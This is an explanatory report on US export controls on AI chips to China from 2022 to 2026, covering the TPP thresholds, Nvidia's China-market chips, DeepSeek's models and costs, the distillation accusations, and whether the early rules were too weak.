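# Whether US controls on AI chip exports to China should have been stricter, before and after DeepSeek

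## What the US controls cover and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. It does this through export controls, which forbid anyone to send listed items to certain destinations or users without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its early revisions made the controls stricter. Since May 2025, some changes have tightened them and others have loosened them.

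In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported training cost. Some observers concluded that the controls had failed, while others thought they had been too weak and that the US should tighten them. Much of this disagreement depends on which chips companies could legally sell to China and when, and that depends on a few technical definitions.

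### Why AI runs on specialised chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making and using it consist mainly of multiplying tables of numbers together. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. A computer's central processor has a small number of versatile cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images in games, has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same step on different data simultaneously. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, attribute the dominance of GPUs in AI to this fit between the arithmetic and the hardware. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, began adding circuits designed specifically to multiply tables. Each circuit could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third, a total of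 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one cycle of the chip's clock. The term "AI chip" covers GPUs and any other processor built for such work.

A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it moves data as well as how fast it does arithmetic. The processor has to receive data fast enough to stay busy, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Chips also have to exchange data with one another, and their interconnect bandwidth is how fast they can do so.

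How much each of these matters depends on the task. Training, which creates a model from data, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Each chip holds only a share of the work, so the chips must keep exchanging results, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. Inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests, needs far fewer chips per request and is often limited by how quickly memory can feed the processor. A chip can therefore be poor for training but good for inference, and an AI company needs compute (processing capacity) for both.

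Few companies can design a competitive AI chip, fewer can manufacture one, and most do only one of the two. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC is the main foundry for advanced chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the contest as one between Nvidia and TSMC on one side and Huawei and SMIC on the other. Nvidia's lead also rests on software. Programmers have built AI tools around CUDA, its programming system, for well over a decade, and Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the equivalents from its American rivals AMD and Intel to be less efficient and less widely used.

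### What BIS does

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of items that need a licence, and advanced AI chips have had their own entry, 3A090, since October 2022. A company that wants to send such a chip to a destination the control covers must apply for a licence, and BIS publishes in advance how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its facts, and under a "presumption of approval", they normally grant the licence. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably without removing any chip from the list, as it did for some chips in January 2026.

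Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so controlling only exports from the United States would achieve little. BIS therefore uses "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American jurisdiction to chips that companies make abroad with certain American technology or software. These rules also let BIS restrict what a foreign foundry may make for a Chinese designer.

Whether DeepSeek's success means the controls failed depends partly on what they were meant to achieve. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the original rule, cites concerns about faster military planning, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. None of these reasons implies that the controls would stop every Chinese company from building a good chatbot. But this narrow aim was never clearly separate from the broader one of limiting China's AI development. BIS also argued that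 China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which items serve which purpose, and a year later it named advanced AI models themselves as a concern because of their possible military uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster, looking back from November 2026, describes the controls as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

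### How the rules measure a chip

BIS expresses a chip's power as its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first major revision, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed the manufacturer advertises. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

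For example, the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip when it appeared in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia advertises 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP, since 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800, just 4% below the A100's, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. (The rule called the first measure "bits × TOPS"; the name TPP came a year later.) Nvidia soon had two products for China that needed no licence, the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links.

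In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. To stop buyers from simply combining many smaller chips, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. Below that came a second tier:

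- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sellers could still send data-centre chips in this lower tier to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fell outside both tiers if their TPP was under 4,800.

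The table shows how the two sets of limits apply to the six Nvidia chips that matter most in the dispute. The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's advertised speeds, and the link speeds are for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. The H20 and H200 came out after the first rule, so the 2022 column is hypothetical for them.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
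|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H800 row explains much of the later argument. For about a year, Chinese companies could lawfully buy a chip with more than three times the rule's TPP threshold because its links were slow enough to keep it outside the rule.

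Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 30 points under 2,400, and its processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9, under the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower tier. The H20 has roughly 15% of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100, and neither rule limited memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that memory is particularly relevant to AI, the use that the controls target. The H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

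A fixed threshold also falls further behind the best chips as they improve. The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the best chip on the way to market in October 2022 and had a little over three times the permitted TPP. The B300, from the next generation, Blackwell, was the best chip Nvidia sold in 2025 and had nearly twelve times the permitted TPP. Even if BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, the gap between what American and Chinese buyers are allowed to buy will widen every year, at least for as long as Chinese buyers depend on American designs.

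### The rules step by step

- October 2022: BIS released the first rule on 7 October, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

- October 2023: BIS replaced the interconnect test with the limits described above, effective 17 November. It extended the licence requirement to many other countries from which chips might travel on to China, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.

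- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers need for their own products. The limit catches memory that moves more than 2 GB/s for each square millimetre of its area, though not memory already packaged with a processor.

- January 2025: BIS published two rules in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which followed a day later, told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approved status or the foundry can show otherwise.

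- April to July 2025: the Trump administration informed Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, without changing the published thresholds. In July it reversed course and said that it would grant the licences.

- May 2025: BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records, it warned companies on the same day that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break US export law.

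- December 2025 and January 2026: the administration agreed to sales of the H200 to approved customers, with a 25% fee for the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January.

- May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for an office or data centre elsewhere. The requirement itself dated from November 2023.

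- November 2026: a new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The H200 decision is the largest single loosening on this list. The new policy covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, so this time BIS also limited memory bandwidth. The conditions include a cap on shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller ships to American users, and a requirement that a US laboratory test the chips before they leave. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change narrows the gap in permitted hardware. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Per dollar, the gap shrinks from 5.16 times to 2.57. These figures compare single chips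 at their theoretical peak, and a country's total compute also depends on how many chips it can get.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its end

The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest of these measures but had the least effect. Earlier rules restricted chip exports to named places, whereas BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required authorisation for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, on terms that varied by country group. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for 18 allies. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These covered the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to deny adversaries the inputs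 to advanced AI and keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that date BIS dropped it, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a simpler one. American companies and several partner governments had also objected to it. But BIS announced the decision only in a press release, so for a year and a half companies had to work with a worldwide licensing system that remained in the regulations but was not enforced. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, in November 2025 to decide whether the press release itself counted as a rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security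 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The November 2026 rule ended this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text. Gonzalez's *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (2026) still covered the rule as current news for compliance officers on 3 December.

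In the October 2023 rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that held restricted chips, and asked cloud providers for comments on possible regulation. A licence requirement aimed at such data centres followed three years later.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the controls should have been stricter earlier is a question about past decisions, mainly the first rule and the year in which the A800 and H800 were legal, then the H20, the memory that China could import until December 2024, and the slow response to rented chips. The evidence is what Chinese companies bought in those years, what they built with it, and what officials could have known. BIS defended the abrupt start of the 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The same reasoning applies to every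 month in which a capable chip stayed on sale, because buyers could stockpile the chips.

Whether to tighten the controls now depends on different facts, such as how many chips China already has, how many more arrive through smuggling or rental, and how soon Huawei and SMIC could replace what Nvidia no longer sells. Any tightening would also start from the rules of December 2026, which are looser on the H200 and tighter on data centres abroad than those of January 2025. Tightening could mean lowering the TPP limit, limiting memory, returning to presumed denial, or just adding inspectors.

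Someone can favor stricter controls for the period before DeepSeek but not after it. They might think that the H800 should never have gone to China, but that new restrictions would do little today because China has since built up its own industry. Someone else might excuse the gaps of 2022 as the errors of a first attempt and still want them closed now that their effects are known. DeepSeek says it trained the model that started the debate using chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its success bears most directly on the earlier period. Drawing conclusions from it about later policy takes further argument.

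## What DeepSeek built, on which chips and at what cost

### A hedge fund with its own data centres

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015. Such funds often run their own data centres, because profits can depend on trading a fraction of a second before a rival, and they hire engineers who are good at making hardware run fast. CSIS traces much of DeepSeek's later skill to this background. According to Liang, High-Flyer had about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many A100s.

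*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the A100 cluster, which dates from 2021. The cluster used a cheaper version of the chip that plugs into ordinary servers, and its network had 122 switches, where Nvidia's standard design would have needed 1,320. Each chip ran at about 83% of the speed it would have had in Nvidia's own system, and the whole cluster cost about half as much. High-Flyer bought these chips before the US restricted them, so a stricter rule in October 2022 would not have kept them out of China.

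High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and published its weights, so anyone could download and run it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 test scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two of the leading American models, though it puts V3 slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

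R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, and R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding. Most of the savings in compute came with V3, although R1 got the public attention.

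### How DeepSeek saved compute

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all of the model's weights, or parameters. V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a routing step sends each token to the eight that suit it best. Each token also passes through one further expert that all tokens share. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put its training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024.

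Other companies had already used mixtures of experts. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chip that holds it becomes a bottleneck while others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised the model during training for uneven routing, which could make it worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score for receiving tokens, which the training program lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused.

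DeepSeek also reduced the memory that the model needs while it runs. For each token in a conversation, a model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation and can fill a chip's fast memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. Its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This mainly makes inference cheaper, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than it explains the low training cost.

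DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors accumulate at such low precision, so the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups and regularly moved partial sums to more precise storage. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. Zhao and colleagues say that no open model of this size had been trained this way before, but according to Patel and colleagues, the leading American laboratories had been doing it privately for some time.

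The H800's slower links were a particular problem for V3, a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel to several of them and back. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends and receives another. It also limited each token to at most four servers, since links between servers are slower than links within them. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units only to move data and programmed them partly in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA. PTX is also an Nvidia product, so DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

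These workarounds took skilled labour, and the 20 units that moved data could not do arithmetic. But the workarounds hid most of the delay, so the interconnect limit in the 2022 rule made training harder without preventing it. The number of chips may have been a tighter constraint. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that it connected just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Liang had already named chip bans, rather than money, as the company's main problem.

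### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek reported V3's cost in hours of H800 time and converted it to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
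| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main training would take about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The total of 2,664,000 chip-hours is plausible for a model of this size. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. H800s running at their advertised 16-bit speed could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in those chip-hours, so the training needed about 39% of that peak, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can check the model's size from the published weights, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

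The figure is the cost of renting chips for the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. Figures from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imply a rough price of $20,000 a chip. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million, more than seven times the figure for the final run. Patel and colleagues compare quoting the $6 million to presenting one item on a product's parts list as the price of the whole product. DeepSeek had been open about what the figure covered, but commentators caused confusion by comparing the cost of one run with the entire budgets of American companies.

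R1 added little to the cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek put R1's training cost at $294,000 in material published with a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper in September 2025. Patel and colleagues had suspected in January that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal a larger stock of chips. The figure DeepSeek eventually gave does not support that suspicion, although it too comes from DeepSeek and leaves out most of the research. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the final run took 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is only about $82,000, so the $294,000 must cover other training as well.

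### How many chips DeepSeek had

The most widely quoted estimate of DeepSeek's total chip stock comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote at the end of January 2025 that they believed the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. V3's training run used about 4% of that number. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion ($1.63 billion in the version CSIS cites) and that operating them cost $944 million.

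| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 | DeepSeek's own paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | DeepSeek confirms 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | Estimate, disputed by Nvidia |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 | Estimate, may include orders not yet delivered |

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on anonymous industry sources and because the chips belong to a pool that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. The analysis is "confident" only that the company's spending on hardware exceeded $500 million, less than a third of the headline figure. That lower number seems safer to rely on, and it is still about 90 times the cost of V3's final run.

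The H100s matter most to the argument over the controls, because DeepSeek could have got them only through smuggling or some other breach of the rules. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has acknowledged owning A100s but not H100s, though it would have good reason not to disclose any H100s it did own. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of V3's design choices make sense only for chips with slow links, such as the H800. That supports the claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company had.

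The total of 50,000 also overstates DeepSeek's computing power. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing power, so 30,000 H20s are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s, and all 50,000 Hopper chips to about 24,500. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, but his comparison counts all Hopper chips equally. If the American chips were mostly H100s, the gap in training power was closer to a factor of four to six.

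### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Days after R1 appeared, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, so he had two reasons to play down the achievement. But he called DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive" and accepted its cost figure for the sake of argument.

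Amodei based his argument on compute multipliers, improvements that give the same model quality for a fraction of the compute. A multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of a $10 million training run to $5 million. Companies find many small multipliers every year and occasionally a large one, and Amodei guessed that together they cut the cost of a given level of quality by a factor of about 4 a year. He also judged V3 to be about 2 times behind the best American models on the scaling curve, meaning that their developers could have matched V3 with half the compute they used. A model made a year later and 2 times behind should therefore cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so he called a bill of $5.6 million for V3 "on-trend at best".

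The annual rate is the best supported of these numbers. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated 1.68 times a year, but that covered only improvements in algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since. Patel and colleagues also cite 4 times a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the gain from algorithms and model design at 3 times a year.

Amodei's assumption about the time between the models is less well supported. He counted a full year of progress, but in the same essay he described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A fourfold yearly gain comes to only 2.2 to 3.2 times over 7 to 10 months.

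The quality gap is the weakest input because Amodei did not measure it. He introduced the factor of 2 with "let's say", and he was comparing a competitor's model with his own company's. V3 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many published tests, though those tests may have missed real differences in, for example, everyday programming.

| Assumptions | How many times cheaper V3 should have been |
|---|---|
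| 4× a year, a full year, V3 2× behind (Amodei) | 8 |
| 4× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 2× behind | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 3× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 2× behind | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| 4× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 equally good | 2.2 to 3.2 |

The actual cost ratio is also uncertain, because Amodei would not give Claude's exact cost. V3 was 3.6 times cheaper if Claude cost $20 million, and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million. So V3 was about on trend if it really was 2 times behind Claude. If it was as good as Claude, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, perhaps by a factor of two. DeepSeek was further ahead when compared with Meta, which had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months earlier and trained it on a similar amount of text. V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama and did better on most tests.

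None of these versions supports the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. CSIS also concludes that the efficiency gain fitted earlier trends, and that people were surprised because a Chinese laboratory had achieved it.

### The market reaction and two policy conclusions

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by more than $600 billion. DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a leading model needed so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them. But DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, so the main change that week was how many people knew about it. Amodei called the fall "baffling", and Patel and colleagues reported that the new models were already raising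 demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had recovered most of the loss by the time CSIS published its study some weeks later.

People drew opposite conclusions about the controls from these events. Many commentators in the US and China concluded that the controls had failed. They argued that DeepSeek had shown a company can build a leading model without huge numbers of the best chips, so withholding those chips achieves little, and that the shortage may even have pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

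Amodei concluded that the controls now mattered even more. He expected companies to put any savings into training better models, so that the best ones would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, despite what DeepSeek had done with a few thousand. He also denied that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought it had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals. That claim depends on the estimate of 50,000 chips, and it is hard to reconcile with the statement by DeepSeek's engineers that regulation limited the size of their cluster.

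DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and it came close to the best models of 2024. This doesn't settle whether the controls should have been stricter, because a few thousand chips might not be enough two years later. That depends on how quickly the compute used for the best models grows relative to efficiency.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from doing it with theirs. If DeepSeek relied on distilling American models, V3 and R1 would be weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab can do with few chips, because American companies would have borne part of the cost.

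There is little evidence on whether DeepSeek trained its 2025 models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI researchers suspected in January 2025 that it had, and Patel and colleagues thought that some of its data seemed to come from OpenAI. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that V3's training data, taken from the web, would have contained some AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not copied such examples, but that other laboratories had since got similar results with DeepSeek's method, which suggests that DeepSeek did not need to copy.

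Much more detailed accusations about DeepSeek's later work came in 2026. In February OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to disguise its activity, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In passages of the submission quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind other companies' services.

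Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, compared with over 13 million for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot AI. DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, both useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

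DeepSeek had turned small ordinary models into reasoning models with about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good exchanges could noticeably improve a model's final stage of training. They could not replace the main training on trillions of tokens, which takes nearly all the chip time.

American agencies joined the accusations of distillation on 8 September 2026 with an advisory that named six Chinese companies. Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Companies can close fraudulent accounts, but it is harder to stop a rival from buying records of other people's conversations with a model, as Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*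 (2026) describes. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from DeepSeek's competitors or the US government, and outsiders cannot check the account data. It is specific enough to make it likely that DeepSeek did some distillation in 2026, but it does not show that V3 or R1 depended on distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. But limits on chips do not directly stop Chinese companies from using distillation to narrow the gap.

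### The models since R1

DeepSeek followed V3 and R1 with several updates and then, on 1 December 2025, with V3.2 (DeepSeek, 2025). A preview of V4 came out in April 2026 and the full V4-Pro in August. V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, is another mixture-of-experts model, with 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek says it did better on some tests than two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). An update on 17 October made it faster and its answers shorter (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

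High-Flyer alone paid for DeepSeek's early work, but by November 2026 DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in funding led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. A company that can raise this much is no longer an example of what a small team can do cheaply, and if chips still hold it back, their price is unlikely to be the reason. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has restricted the company and its models in civilian federal purchasing, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

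## The case that the early controls were too weak

DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China for only about a year, and some supporters of the controls see allowing those sales as an avoidable mistake. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, attributes DeepSeek's success "in large part" to flaws in the October 2022 rule. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the policy research institute RAND, makes much the same argument. All three think the US could have closed the gaps that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used.

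The dates of the rules are public, but many of the quantities come from officials and industry insiders whom Allen does not name. Allen, Lin and Heim also favour strong controls, which gives them a reason to blame poor execution rather than the policy. But former officials have since admitted some of the same mistakes, and that part of the case is well supported.

### The A800 and H800

President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia was preparing to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

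Officials expected the October 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017. They knew that Nvidia might escape the rule by designing a chip that stayed under just one of its two limits, but they assumed this would take several years, as new AI chips usually do.

Nvidia was able to meet the early rule without designing a new chip. Large chips often have small manufacturing defects, so designers include spare circuits and a way to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia does this with tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after a chip is made. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s, which slowed only the chips' links to each other. The H800 took some minor re-engineering. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported on the A800 soon after the rule came out.

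In August 2022, Nvidia warned that the restrictions put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). In the year to the end of October 2023, its sales to China exceeded $9 billion. That total includes chips that few people use for AI, and nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of it came from the A800 and H800. But those two chips were so similar to the A100 and H100 that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle the originals in large numbers.

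Former officials told Allen that the government knew internally by December 2022 that it had a problem, and RAND puts the discovery only a month after the original rule. BIS still didn't issue a new rule until 17 October 2023. On 29 June, TechCentral's *US plans new AI chip export controls aimed at Nvidia* (2023) had reported that the Commerce Department would tighten the limits, partly because of the A800, and expected to do so in July. Chinese buyers therefore had more than three months' warning.

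Disagreement within the government caused at least some of the delay. Four former officials told The Wire China that agencies had argued for months about where to set the new limit. According to one person, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies refused. If that is right, Commerce was willing to leave the gap open even after the agencies understood it.

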